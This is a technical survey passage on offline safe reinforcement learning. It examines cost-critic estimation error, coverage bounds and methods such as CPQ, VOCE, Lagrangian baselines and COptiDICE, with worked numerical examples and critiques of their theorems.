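Some of the most direct measurements of cost-critic error come from online training, where researchers can run the current policy and compare its real cost with the critic's estimate. Wu and colleagues did this for SAC-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from stored past experience. At intervals during training, they subtracted the average discounted cost of 100 episodes from the critic's estimate. On both tasks they show, the critic severely underestimated cost and the policy did poorly at staying within the cost limit. With the ensemble rule and k = 2, the estimate became an approximate upper bound on the true cost.

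Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on two other methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian, with 1,000 episodes per measurement. Both methods' critics consistently underestimated cost by a significant margin in several environments. This is worrying for offline learning because both methods collect new episodes as they train, so missing data can't be the main explanation. Selection among noisy estimates seems to be enough to cause the error. Learning from a fixed log adds extrapolation error, and the learner can't collect new episodes to correct its estimates. The size of the error doesn't carry over directly to offline methods, though, because they usually keep the policy closer to the data.

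Le and colleagues report more encouraging results for a fixed log. They took a single policy, estimated its constraint cost by fitted Q evaluation and by three methods that use importance weights, and compared the estimates with the true value. They repeated this 30 times for each of several random subsets of the log, from 10% of the rows to all of them. In FrozenLake, a grid of 64 squares with holes to avoid, the log had 5,000 episodes. Fitted Q evaluation was about as accurate there as the best of the other methods, and it approached the true cost as the data grew. In a car-racing game whose state is a 96 × 96-pixel colour image, the log had about 94,000 rows. Fitted Q evaluation was clearly more accurate in this game than the alternatives, which the researchers considered too inaccurate for their purpose.

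These conditions were favourable, however. The behaviour policies in both environments included random actions, the car had only 12 possible actions, and each test evaluated one given policy rather than searching many for the lowest estimate. The good results support using fitted Q evaluation to check a finished policy, but they are much weaker evidence that it works on a policy trained throughout to choose actions with low estimated cost. Opinions in the field are mixed, and *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes off-policy evaluation as too unstable to use in its practical algorithm.

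Errors can also vary widely between tasks. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest estimate from an ensemble of cost critics to screen a policy's actions during deployment. On episodes unlike the training data, its prediction error was largest for SafetyHalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and the screening also made that robot's behaviour more conservative. The paper presents this rule as a heuristic, with no guarantee that the highest estimate will exceed the true cost.

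### When the log covers the policy

Theoretical guarantees on an estimate's accuracy depend mostly on coverage. For the simplest case, an environment with finitely many states and no randomness, Fujimoto and colleagues prove that extrapolation error disappears if the policy only reaches states and takes actions that the dataset contains.

For larger problems, the usual measure is the ratio d^π / d^D from earlier. If a situation is 50 times as frequent under the policy as in the log, the ratio there is 50, and an error that was negligible on average in the log counts 50 times as much. If the situation never appears in the log, the ratio is infinite. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that common measures of this kind do not depend on the reward function. A log therefore covers a policy equally well for reward and for cost, though rare violations can still make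 the cost harder to estimate.

Le and colleagues turn coverage into a bound on the error of fitted Q evaluation. After K rounds, with high probability,

|error| ≤ (γ^½ / (1 − γ)^(3/2)) × [ √β · (2d + ε) + 2 · γ^(K/2) · C_max / (1 − γ)^½ ]

Here β measures the worst mismatch between the log and the situations that any sequence of policies could reach, d is the error that remains because the critic cannot represent the backups exactly, ε is the error from limited data, and C_max is the largest cost of one step. The last term shrinks to zero as the rounds continue.

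They also give a condition that keeps β finite. If no policy visits any state more than L times as often as it appears in the log, and the behaviour policy takes every action with a probability above 1/M, then β is at most L × M. With L = 5 and M = 20, that is 100. For γ = 0.99, the factor in front of the bracket is about 995. Even with a critic that can represent every backup and unlimited rounds, guaranteeing an error below 1 would require 995 × 10 × ε < 1, so ε would have to be about 0.0001. The number of rows needed grows with 1/ε², which here is 100 million, multiplied by further constants. The accurate results with 94,000 rows show that the bound is very pessimistic for some problems, but it still shows what the error depends on.

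Coverage can fail even in a simple environment. Le and colleagues mention a "combination lock", in which only the right sequence of actions leads to the last state. With 30 steps and two buttons at each, random presses would succeed about once in a billion attempts. A log of a million such attempts would almost certainly contain no information about the last state, but a policy that follows the right sequence would reach it.

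A bound of this type also rests on an assumption that the log alone cannot confirm, because calculating d^π requires knowing where the policy would go, including places the log does not show. Chen and colleagues proved a similar bound for re-evaluating an offline policy on its own training data, assuming that the ratio has a finite maximum. In their experiments, the estimates for unfamiliar actions were still too optimistic, which they attribute to incomplete coverage and imperfect critics.

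### Upper bounds on the true cost

Any cost estimate has some error, and Lee and colleagues found that constraining the plain estimate can lead to severe violations in the real environment. They proposed a safer test, which requires an upper bound on the cost to be within the limit. If the logs were collected many times over, a 95% upper bound would fall below the true cost at most 5% of the time.

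Episodes collected by running the policy make it easy to get an upper bound on its expected cost. If episode costs lie between 0 and 100, adding 3.9 to the average of 1,000 independent episodes gives a 95% upper bound by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities. The same inequality works for importance-weighted episodes, but the margin grows with the largest possible weighted cost. With weights of up to 13,800, the margin is about 53,000, so the bound is valid but useless, since the true expected cost can't exceed 100.

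Tighter methods rely on more assumptions. The bootstrap randomly resamples the log to create many new datasets, estimates the policy's cost on each, and takes a high percentile of the results. Lee and colleagues consider that this takes too much computation to repeat during training, because every resampled dataset needs its own evaluation. They adapt CoinDICE, which finds the reweighting of the log that gives the highest estimated cost while satisfying the balance condition on visits and keeping the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original log within a tolerance ε. This highest cost is the upper bound, which equals the ordinary estimate when ε = 0 and rises as ε increases.

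For CoinDICE, a tolerance of 3.84 divided by the number of samples gives exactly 95% confidence only in the limit of infinite data. COptiDICE reduces the computation by taking the visit ratios as given, and lets the user choose the tolerance. Its upper bound is therefore better treated as an adjustable safety margin than as a guarantee at a known confidence level.

Resampling and reweighting cannot add situations that are missing from the log. If none of the 20 logged attempts at a manoeuvre ended in a crash, reweighting them will not produce one. The steps within an episode also depend on one another, so 1,000 drives of 1,000 steps each provide much less evidence than a million independent observations would.

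Selection can make both estimates and bounds misleading. A 95% bound applies to a policy chosen without looking at the data used to calculate the bound. If ten unsafe policies are tested this way and each bound has an independent 5% chance of failing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the policies passes. Training compares far more than ten policies. A simple precaution is to hold back part of the log, train on the rest, and use the held-back part to calculate the bound for the finished policy. This works only once, because trying another policy after a failed check introduces selection again.

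## Constraints penalized Q-learning, step by step

Training can favour actions whose cost the critic underestimates, and checking the finished policy does not prevent this. Constraints penalized Q-learning (CPQ), introduced by Xu and colleagues in 2021, raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions above the limit during training, so that they count as unsafe. It then lets the reward critic and the policy use only actions that count as safe. CPQ therefore needs no separate rule to keep the policy close to the logged behaviour. In the overtaking example, that rule made the cost limit unreachable.

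### Detecting unfamiliar actions

CPQ begins by training a *conditional variational autoencoder* on the log. This model consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes a state and an action and outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a short numerical code z. The decoder tries to reconstruct the action from the state and a code drawn from that distribution. Training maximises

E[ log p(a | s, z) ] − β · KL( N(μ, σ) ‖ N(0, 1) )

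The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a charge for codes that differ from a standard normal distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and weighted by β = 1.5. Common actions account for most of this charge, so the networks tend to give them codes near the centre and to leave rare actions further out. CPQ uses the divergence as a measure of unfamiliarity. When the code is a single number, it equals

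KL = ½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

An action with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.8 has a divergence of about 0.17, and one with μ = 2.5 and σ = 0.5 has a divergence of about 3.4. If the threshold d is 2, CPQ flags only the second action as unfamiliar.

Xu and colleagues set the threshold d to a percentile of the divergences in the log. They tried the 50th, 75th and 99th percentiles, and the 75th worked best. At that setting, a quarter of the logged actions have divergences above d, so CPQ would flag them if the policy produced them. CPQ samples ten actions from the policy in each state. If flags were independent and equally common in every state, even a policy that copied the log perfectly would have at least one action flagged in about 94% of states.

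The detector can also miss unfamiliar actions, because the encoder trains only on logged actions and may place a completely new one near the centre.

CPQ uses this model only to detect out-of-distribution actions. BCQ draws candidate actions from the same kind of model, and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* uses one as the policy.

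### Raising the estimated cost

The cost critic then trains on an ordinary Bellman backup with one extra term:

minimise E[ (Q_c(s, a) − (c + γ · Q_c(s′, a′)))² ] − α · E[ Q_c(s, ã) ]

Here a′ comes from the policy, ã is a flagged action in a logged state, and ν is the distribution of flagged actions. The algorithm minimises the whole expression, so the minus sign before α makes it raise Q_c for flagged actions. For logged actions, the squared error pulls the estimate back towards the backup. The extra term disappears in states with no flagged actions.

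During training, the weight α rises while the average estimate for flagged actions is below 1.5 × l and falls once the average is higher. With a limit l of 10, the target is 15, which leaves some margin for error. But the target applies to an average, so two flagged actions with estimates of 25 and 5 would meet it even though the second still looks safe.

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL), a 2020 method that considers only reward, inspired this penalty. CQL lowers the estimated reward of the policy's actions relative to the logged ones, and *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) describes CPQ as an extension of this idea to safety. Copying CQL directly would raise the estimated cost of every action the policy proposes. Xu and colleagues reject this because it would also penalise the policy for choosing familiar actions, so they need a way to detect unfamiliar ones.

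### Leaving unsafe actions out

CPQ uses the cost critic as a filter in two places. One is the reward backup:

Q_r(s, a) = r + γ · E[ 1(Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ l) · Q_r(s′, a′) ]

The indicator 1(·) equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so an action that fails the test contributes nothing to the value of earlier actions. The other place is the training of the policy, or *actor*:

maximise E[ 1(Q_c(s, a) ≤ l) · Q_r(s, a) ]

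Suppose a car approaches a state with three possible actions, the limit is 10, the immediate reward is 1, and γ = 0.99.

| Next action | Policy probability | Q_r | Q_c | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | yes |
| Overtake | 0.3 | 20 | 12 | no |
| Swerve (unfamiliar) | 0.2 | 50 | 15 | no |

An ordinary backup gives 1 + 0.99 × (3 + 6 + 10) = 19.81, and about half of that comes from a guess about swerving. CPQ's backup gives 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97. The actor then shifts its probability to braking, and the next backup rises to 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94.

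CPQ keeps rows from unsafe episodes in the training data, so it can stitch parts of different episodes together. In the earlier example with two episodes and a limit of 5, CPQ would reject episode A's high-cost second half, use B's instead, and value A's opening at 6 + 3 = 9.

### Why the multiplier went

The more common approach is to maximise Q_r − λ · Q_c, where the Lagrange multiplier λ rises when estimated cost exceeds the limit. Xu and colleagues report that this did not work well in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. They blame the penalty, which makes the cost critic "distorted". The penalty deliberately makes cost estimates too high for unfamiliar actions, and because a neural network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, some of the increase spreads to familiar actions nearby.

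Suppose a familiar action has a true cost of 4, the critic estimates 8, and the limit is 10. With λ = 1, the objective subtracts 8 instead of 4, so the action loses to any alternative that also costs 4, has an accurate estimate and earns up to 4 less reward. Inflated estimates can also raise λ. The filter only checks whether an estimate exceeds the limit, so this error doesn't affect it. But if the true cost is 9.5 and the estimate is 10.5, a much smaller error makes the filter remove the action, while the objective with λ = 1 would subtract only one extra unit.

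CPQ still contains a multiplier, α, which is adjusted in the same way as λ. But α controls how strongly the critic raises the cost of flagged actions, not how the policy weighs cost against reward.

### The first theorem, with numbers

Xu and colleagues prove that a large enough α lifts the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions above the limit. If the critic is a table with a separate entry for each state and action, repeated updates lead to

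Q̂_c = Q_c + (α/2) · (I − γP)⁻¹ [ ν / π_β ]

Q̂_c is the learned estimate and Q_c the true value. P is the matrix of transition probabilities between state-action pairs under the policy, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by (I − γP)⁻¹ sums the ratio ν / π_β over the current step and all later ones, discounted by γ per step.

The formula is easiest to follow when the episode ends after one step. The part of the loss that concerns a single action is then

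π_β · (Q̂_c − Q_c)² − α · ν · Q̂_c

Setting the derivative to zero gives Q̂_c = Q_c + (α/2) · ν / π_β. Suppose the limit is 10 and an action has a true cost of 4. The action has a probability of 0.02 in the log and 0.5 under the policy. For now, the penalty applies to everything the policy proposes, so ν is also 0.5. Then ν / π_β is 25, and the estimate rises by 12.5 × α. It must rise by 6 to reach the limit, so α must be at least 0.48.

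With the same α, the estimated cost of an action with probability 0.6 in the log and 0.05 under the policy rises by only 0.24 × 0.05 / 0.6 = 0.02. The penalty therefore applies mainly to actions that are likely under the policy but rare or absent in the log.

The small increases add up over many steps. The experiments used γ = 0.995, so an increase of 0.02 at every step would total 0.02 / (1 − 0.995) = 4. Penalising familiar actions by mistake can therefore considerably inflate the estimated cost of ordinary behaviour.

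The theorem also requires every flagged action to have some probability in the log, which excludes the most important cases. The action above qualifies because 2% of the logged actions match it. For an action that never appears, π_β is zero and the ratio is infinite. The squared error then does not hold the estimate down, and in a table the estimate would grow without limit. An increase is in the safe direction, but the theorem no longer gives its size. In practice, the automatic adjustment of α and the way the network generalises limit the increase. When actions are continuous, as in the robot experiments, almost any action the policy proposes is missing from the log in that exact state, so the condition nearly always fails.

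Xu and colleagues also make a mistake in the proof when they describe I − γP as a matrix with no negative entries. Its inverse has no negative entries, but I − γP generally has one wherever one state-action pair leads to a different one. As a result, the minimum they give for α can be too small.

Suppose all true costs are 0, the limit is 10, γ = 0.99, and the policy takes only familiar, unflagged actions after a single unfamiliar one. The theorem's formula multiplies the shortfall of 10 by 1 − γ, and the resulting α can raise the unfamiliar action's estimate by as little as 0.1. To repair the theorem, let ε be the largest value of π_β / ν among the flagged actions. Then α = 2ε times the largest shortfall is always enough, because later steps can only add to the increase. In the one-step example, that is 2 × 0.04 × 6 = 0.48, as before. The mistake doesn't affect the experiments, because the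 algorithm adjusts α automatically instead of computing it from the theorem.

### A guarantee about the critic

The second theorem has two parts. The safety part is that the policy's estimated cost ends up at or below l in every logged state. This follows almost directly from the filter, because if the policy takes only actions with Q̂_c ≤ l, the average of Q̂_c over its actions can't exceed l. But this bounds only the learned critic's estimate, and the limit applies to the true cost.

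If the critic were exact apart from the penalty, the true cost would also be within the limit, because the penalty only adds to the estimate. Real critics have the other errors described in the previous section. The penalty addresses underestimates for unfamiliar actions but does little about those for familiar ones. For example, the manoeuvre that causes a crash 5% of the time but caused none in 20 logged attempts is familiar, so the detector should not flag it. Its estimated cost is low, so it passes the filter. CPQ also trains only one cost critic, so it cannot use disagreement between critics to detect noisy estimates.

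The other part bounds the gap between the estimated reward and the reward of the best safe policy that the data support:

gap ≤ (4γ / (1 − γ)³) · G(ε) · √δ

Here δ bounds the squared error of one backup, and G(ε) = √((1 − γ)/γ) + √(ε/g), where g is the lowest frequency in the log among the states the policy visits. With γ = 0.995, the first factor is about 32 million. Even if ε/g were zero, guaranteeing a gap below 1 would require δ below about 2 × 10⁻¹³, which is smaller than a neural network can achieve.

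The term with ε is also doubtful. In the appendix, Xu and colleagues derive it with 1 − ε but write ε in the result. This matters because they recommend adjusting the detector's threshold to make G(ε) small, and the two versions can require opposite adjustments.

### What the filter rewards and overlooks

Replacing the value of an unsafe action with zero is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative. Xu and colleagues assume nonnegative rewards in their definitions, but many tasks give negative rewards for time or effort. If the only safe action has a Q_r of −5, an unsafe action valued at 0 looks better, and the actor learns to choose it. Adding a constant to every reward solves the problem when all episodes have the same length. When an episode can end early, the constant also rewards the agent for prolonging it, which may change the task.

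A separate problem is that CPQ compares Q_c, which covers only future cost, with the full limit l in every state, regardless of the cost already incurred in the episode. Suppose the limit is 10, and half of all drives incur a cost of 8 early on and another 6 later, while the other half incur none. The expected future cost is 7 at the start and 6 after the early incident, so both states pass the check, even though half the drives end with a total cost of 14.

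This fits Xu and colleagues' definition of the constraint, because the limit applies to the average and the test in the starting state already includes everything that follows.

In other situations, the filter is stricter than the constraint. The constraint discounts cost from the start of the episode, while Q_c discounts it from the current state. With γ = 0.995, an action at step 500 with a future cost of 40 adds only about 3.3 to the discounted total, but the filter rejects it. The filter also doesn't account for how rarely a state occurs. If one drive in a hundred reaches a state where every action has a future cost of 12, that state adds at most 0.12 to the average, but the filter still rejects every action there.

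In such a state, the actor's objective is zero for every action, so the actor gets no training signal. An action with a cost of 12 counts the same as one with a cost of 80. The policy's behaviour there depends on how the network generalises from other states. A multiplier would still favour the lower-cost action, since Q_r − λ · Q_c falls as cost rises, but CPQ lost this advantage when it dropped the multiplier.

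CPQ also does not distinguish between known dangerous actions and unknown ones in these states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) argues that when the data contain no safe action, trying an unknown and possibly safe one is better than choosing one that is certainly dangerous. The paper trains a separate recovery policy that is allowed to try unknown actions. The argument is convincing only if the known actions are that dangerous, and a cost critic distorted by a penalty may not be reliable enough to establish this.

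The reward backup gives these states a value of zero, which makes the policy less likely to choose actions that lead to them. This doesn't help if chance or an earlier error takes the policy there anyway. The filter isn't active after deployment either. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* contrasts CPQ, which screens actions while improving the policy, with its own method, which checks each proposed action at deployment.

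### The original experiments

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the running HalfCheetah. They used the standard task rewards and defined cost as the torque applied to the joints, reasoning that high torque wears out motors. The limit on discounted cost was 30, which corresponds to a steady cost of about 0.15 per step.

Each dataset had 2 million samples. Half came from a safe policy with low reward, trained with CPO under the limit of 30. The other half came from an unsafe policy with high reward, trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, without regard to cost. The researchers trained CPQ and the competing methods for 500,000 steps and ran ten test episodes every 5,000 steps.

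"Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning" compares CPQ with four baselines. BC-Safe imitates only the safe half of the data. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag keep the policy close to the logged data and penalize cost with a Lagrange multiplier. CBPL extends the method of Le and colleagues to continuous actions.

CPQ earned more reward than the baselines while staying within the cost limit. CBPL diverged on all three robots, which the paper attributes to large errors in the estimated values of unfamiliar actions. BEAR-Lag uses one multiplier for cost and another for distance from the data. The two multipliers rose in turn, each in response to its own constraint, until reward had little influence on the policy. BCQ-Lag did better but improved unevenly for a similar reason. These failures fit the argument that limiting cost conflicts with keeping the policy close to the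 data when half the data are unsafe.

CPQ's advantage over BC-Safe shows that CPQ did more than copy the safe policy. It also adapted to other limits, while BC-Safe can only reproduce the limit under which its data were collected. Since l appears in both the filter and the target for flagged actions, changing it requires retraining CPQ, but on the same log.

CPQ's cost was sometimes well below the limit, so it could have earned more reward. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the detector marking some familiar actions as unfamiliar, which raises their estimated cost unnecessarily. They suggest better detection as future work. These errors are unavoidable with the best threshold, the 75th percentile, because a quarter of the logged actions fall above it. The 50th percentile did worse because it was too strict, and the 99th because it was too tolerant.

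This is good evidence that the method can work, but the test was fairly easy. Torque has a cost at every step and depends directly on the action, so every row gives the critic useful information, far more than a log of rare collisions would. The paper presents the results as curves and does not report how many independent training runs they include. The comparison that favoured the 75th percentile relied on running policies in the simulator, which is not possible in a strictly offline setting. Later researchers tested CPQ on the 38 tasks of the DSRL benchmark (covered in its own section), and Chen and colleagues used CPQ as the starting point for further training online.

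### VOCE and later variants

In *VOCE*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2023) object that CPQ cuts episodes short during policy updates once they exceed the constraint. A zero in the reward backup has the same effect as ending the episode at that point. They argue that this strict restriction makes it hard to find the policy with the highest reward.

VOCE keeps the penalty that raises the cost of unfamiliar actions and adds the corresponding penalty for reward, which lowers the estimates for unfamiliar actions as CQL does. It also brings back the multiplier. In each state, VOCE computes a target distribution over actions,

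q(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp( (Q_r(s, a) − λ · Q_c(s, a)) / η )

and then trains the policy to imitate it. The multiplier λ enforces the cost limit, and η controls how far the target may move from the current policy.

Suppose two actions are equally likely under the current policy, with λ = 0.5 and η = 2. The first has a Q_r of 10 and a Q_c of 4, and the second has 12 and 12. The exponents are 4 and 3, so the target probabilities are about 73% for the first action and 27% for the second. With a limit of 10, CPQ would exclude the second action. VOCE can sometimes use it as long as average cost stays within the limit, and still favors the less costly action in a state where every option exceeds the limit.

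The theory in VOCE also accounts for limited data, which CPQ's first theorem leaves out. For the estimated cost to be an upper bound on the true cost, the penalty weight χ must satisfy

χ ≥ ( K · C_max / ((1 − γ) · √n) ) · ( π_β / π_R )

Here n is the number of times the action appears in the log in that state, π_R is the distribution of penalised actions, C_max is the largest cost of a single step, and K is a constant that depends on the desired confidence. With K = C_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and π_R / π_β = 25, χ must be at least 0.4 if the action appears 100 times and at least 2 if it appears 4 times.

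The condition still requires some data on every penalised action, as in CPQ. An action that never receives the penalty has π_R = 0, so no finite χ satisfies the condition for it. The upper bound therefore isn't guaranteed for unpenalised actions, even though their estimates also contain sampling error.

Guan and colleagues tested VOCE on four tasks in which a simulated robot reaches goals or presses buttons among obstacles. In the datasets, 40%, 60% or 80% of the episodes were safe. VOCE earned more reward than BCQ-Lag, COptiDICE and C-CRR, another offline method with a cost critic and a multiplier. In the two goal tasks, it stayed within the limit at every proportion of safe data. In the button tasks, where some obstacles move, it had trouble staying safe when few episodes were safe, but its cost was still lower than the others'. The results are averages over three training runs. The experiments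 didn't include CPQ, so they don't test the objection to its filter.

The researchers also removed each penalty in turn. Without the penalty on reward, VOCE earned much less reward. Without the penalty on cost, reward stayed about the same or rose, but cost exceeded the limit on some tasks. The last result supports CPQ's central idea, that raising the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions makes a policy safer, in a method that lacks CPQ's filter.

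Another experiment varied the share of safe episodes from 50% to 100%. VOCE earned the most reward when 70% to 90% of episodes were safe, and a dataset with no unsafe episodes could reduce reward and even raise cost. This agrees with PROCO's evidence that violations are worth keeping in the dataset.

The guarantee is weaker in practice than it looks, because the upper bound requires χ to exceed a positive number. VOCE adjusts its penalty weights automatically, and on the button task for which the paper plots them, both fell towards zero as training converged, so the bound cannot hold at that point. Training was also slow, at about 3.1 seconds per step compared with 0.11 for BCQ-Lag and 0.04 for COptiDICE, though the trained policy takes well under a millisecond to choose an action.

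Later methods adapt parts of this approach. *POCE* (Guan, Shen and colleagues, 2024) combines conservative estimates with limits on both accumulated cost and the cost in each state. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a sequence model to imitate logged behaviour and uses learned reward and cost critics to penalise it for actions with low reward or high cost. The critics adjust what the model imitates, so even an action with a high estimated cost still affects training.

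## Methods that weigh cost against reward with a multiplier

Xu and colleagues dropped the Lagrange multiplier because it worked poorly with their distorted cost critic. Most competing methods kept it, and it remains a popular way to enforce a cost limit offline. How well it works depends largely on the cost estimate used to adjust it.

### From a limit to a price

Let J_r(π) and J_c(π) be the expected discounted reward and cost of a policy π. The *Lagrangian* combines them with the limit l and a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

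L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − l)

If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and L falls without bound as λ grows. If the policy meets the limit, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals J_r(π). The policy with the highest worst-case value of L is therefore the safe policy with the highest J_r(π).

Training algorithms work from the other direction. With λ fixed, maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with r − λc as the reward. After improving the policy, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier:

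λ ← max(0, λ + η · (Ĵ_c − l))

Here Ĵ_c is the estimated cost and η is a step size. Le and colleagues explain that this reversal leaves the solution unchanged if some policy stays strictly under the limit and the learner may mix policies at random.

Suppose a car can drive a road in two ways. Fast driving earns a reward of 20 at a cost of 16, and slow driving earns 12 at a cost of 4. With a limit of 10 on average cost, the best safe behaviour is to drive fast half the time, for an average reward of 16. The table shows how λ changes from a starting value of 0.3 with η = 0.1, when the policy always chooses the way of driving with the higher estimated value of r − λc. In each of the last two columns, one cost estimate is wrong.

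| Update | Accurate estimates | Fast driving estimated at 9 | Slow driving estimated at 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 (fast) | 0.3 (fast) | 0.3 (fast) |
| 1 | 0.9 (slow) | 0.2 (fast) | 0.9 (fast) |
| 2 | 0.3 (fast) | 0.1 (fast) | 1.5 (fast) |
| 3 | 0.9 (slow) | 0 (fast) | 2.1 (slow) |
| 4 | 0.3 (fast) | 0 (fast) | 2.2 (slow) |

The underestimate reduces λ to zero, and the policy keeps driving fast at a true cost of 16. The overestimate makes λ rise by 0.1 at every further update, because no available behaviour has an estimated cost under 10. The policy settles on slow driving and gives up reward that the limit would have allowed. The growth of λ is more harmful with a neural network. At λ = 100, a difference of 0.08 in estimated cost offsets the whole 8-point difference in reward, so training mostly follows noise in the cost critic.

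Even with accurate estimates, the policy never stops alternating between fast and slow, and only the average over updates has the right cost. Stopping after an even number of updates would leave a policy with a cost of 16.

### A game between policy and multiplier

Le and colleagues built their 2019 method around that average. They treat training as a game in which one player picks a policy to maximise L and the other picks a multiplier to minimise it. In each round, the policy player solves the problem for the current λ by fitted Q iteration, which resembles fitted Q evaluation but backs up the value of the best action instead of the value of a fixed policy's action. Fitted Q evaluation then estimates the new policy's cost, and the multiplier player responds with a *no-regret* algorithm, one whose average result approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The game stops when neither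 player could gain more than a tolerance ω by deviating from its average play. The method outputs a mixture of all the policies so far, and the system draws one at random at the start of each episode.

The multiplier needs a cap B, and a short argument shows what the cap does. At the end of the game, the mixture's reward minus B times its excess cost is within ω of the best safe policy's reward, or better. Rearranging gives

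excess cost ≤ (reward gained over the best safe policy + ω) / B

On the two-speed road, breaking the limit can gain at most 4. With ω = 1, the excess is at most 0.5 when B = 10 and at most 10 when B = 0.5. A cap of 0.5 on λ does fail here, because fast driving remains the better choice until λ passes 2/3.

However, raising B increases the number of rounds in the convergence guarantee, which grows with B², and the number of rows of data in the final theorem, which grows with up to B⁴. The argument above also assumes exact evaluation. In the theorem that accounts for estimation error, as printed, the allowance for excess cost is always at least twice the largest one-step cost, however large B is. In FrozenLake, the grid with holes, a fall has a cost of 1 and ends the episode. The total cost can't exceed 1, so an allowance of 2 guarantees nothing.

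The theorem also requires the same broad data coverage as the bound on fitted Q evaluation. A log of competent driving lacks this coverage if incompetent driving would reach states that are not in the log.

The experiments went better than the theorem would suggest. In FrozenLake, Le and colleagues limited the chance of falling into a hole to 0.1, about 75% of the behaviour policy's rate. The learned policies always met this limit in tests and approached the performance of an online method trained without any constraint. In the car-racing game, they limited braking and distance from the centre of the lane, each to 75% of an online driver's level. The mixture broke the braking limit in early rounds and then satisfied both limits. A competing method that trained once with each of the same multipliers didn't satisfy the constraints to an acceptable degree.

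A mixture provides only weak safety, though, because like policy A in the first section, it can meet the limit on average while exceeding it in some episodes. Le and colleagues suggest choosing the single policy with the best estimates instead, but those estimates are noisy, so this can again select an unsafe policy that looks safe. The method also works only with a finite set of actions.

### BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian

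For continuous actions, a simple option is to add a multiplier to an existing offline method. BCQ draws candidate actions from a generative model of the log, adjusts them slightly, and takes the one with the highest Q_r. BCQ-Lagrangian (BCQ-Lag) ranks the candidates by Q_r − λ · Q_c instead. If careful actions make up one in a thousand of those logged in a state, ten candidates will include one only about 1% of the time, and otherwise no value of λ can make the policy choose one.

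BEAR lets the policy propose its own actions but limits their distance D from the logged ones to a tolerance ξ. BEAR-Lagrangian (BEAR-Lag) therefore has a multiplier for each limit:

maximise E[ Q_r(s, a) − λ · Q_c(s, a) ] − α · (D(π, π_β) − ξ)

In the overtaking example from the first section, no policy could satisfy both limits. A policy that overtakes 30% of the time has a cost of 12, above the limit of 10, and a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.08, above the tolerance of 0.05. (BEAR measures distance differently, but Kullback–Leibler divergence makes the arithmetic simpler.) Both multipliers therefore keep rising. BEAR-Lag failed in this way in the experiments by Xu and colleagues.

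Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of unsafe data in 10,000 small, randomly generated problems with a limit of 0.1 on average cost. When the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.09, staying close to it helped both reward and safety. When its cost was 0.11, every baseline severely violated the limit, including one that used a multiplier while staying close to the data. The problems were small enough to solve exactly, so neural network training can't have caused the violations.

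*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested BEAR-Lag on eight robot tasks from the DSRL benchmark with a tight cost limit of 5. The normalised cost was between 7 and 30 on seven tasks. On the eighth, the cost was zero, but the reward was also close to zero. These outcomes fit the two runaway columns in the table above, but the paper doesn't report the multipliers needed to confirm the match.

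### COptiDICE: optimising visits instead of actions

A method like BEAR-Lag trains a critic, a policy and a multiplier at once, and each depends on the other two. Lee and colleagues consider this very unstable in practice. COptiDICE replaces the three objectives with one by choosing how often each state-action pair should occur. Let d be those discounted visit frequencies and d^D the frequencies in the log:

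maximise E_d[ r ] − α · D_f(d, d^D)  subject to  E_d[ c ] ≤ (1 − γ) · l

The frequencies must also satisfy the balance condition on visits. D_f measures how much they differ from those in the log, and α sets the weight on that difference. The factor 1 − γ converts the limit on a discounted total into a limit per step.

The balance condition gets its own multiplier, ν(s), which plays the role of a state's value. For given λ and ν, the best weight w = d / d^D for each logged row has a closed form. With one simple choice of D_f it is

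w = max(0, 1 + e/α),  where  e = r − λc + γ · ν(s′) − ν(s)

Suppose a row of the log records an overtaking manoeuvre with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, γ · ν(s′) equals ν(s), and α = 2. The row's weight is 1.5 at λ = 0, 0.5 at λ = 2, and 0 from λ = 3. The policy imitates the log with these weights, so it imitates rows with a cost less as λ rises. With α = 20, the same row still has a weight of 0.9 at λ = 3, so staying close to unsafe data is a problem here too.

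The multiplier update compares the limit with an upper estimate of cost, obtained by reweighting the logged data pessimistically as described earlier. In the random problems with unsafe data, only the version with the upper estimate generally met the limit. On simulated robots, the version without it often violated the limit, severely so when 80% of the episodes were unsafe, while the upper estimate made the policy much more robust. With very little data, using the upper estimate reduced reward.

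The advantage didn't carry over to later benchmarks. On the same eight DSRL tasks, with a cost limit of 5, COptiDICE stayed within the limit on one of them, and its normalised cost reached as much as 17.4 on the others.

### What the semi-gradient version corrects

Kim and colleagues identify one reason methods of this type perform worse than others on large problems. The optimal weights can be zero for every action in a state, in which case weighted imitation gives the policy no training signal there, even though the log contains the state. Later methods avoid this with a *semi-gradient*, which treats ν(s′) as a fixed target when updating ν, much as Q-learning does. Kim and colleagues prove that with this change, at least one action in every state keeps a positive weight.

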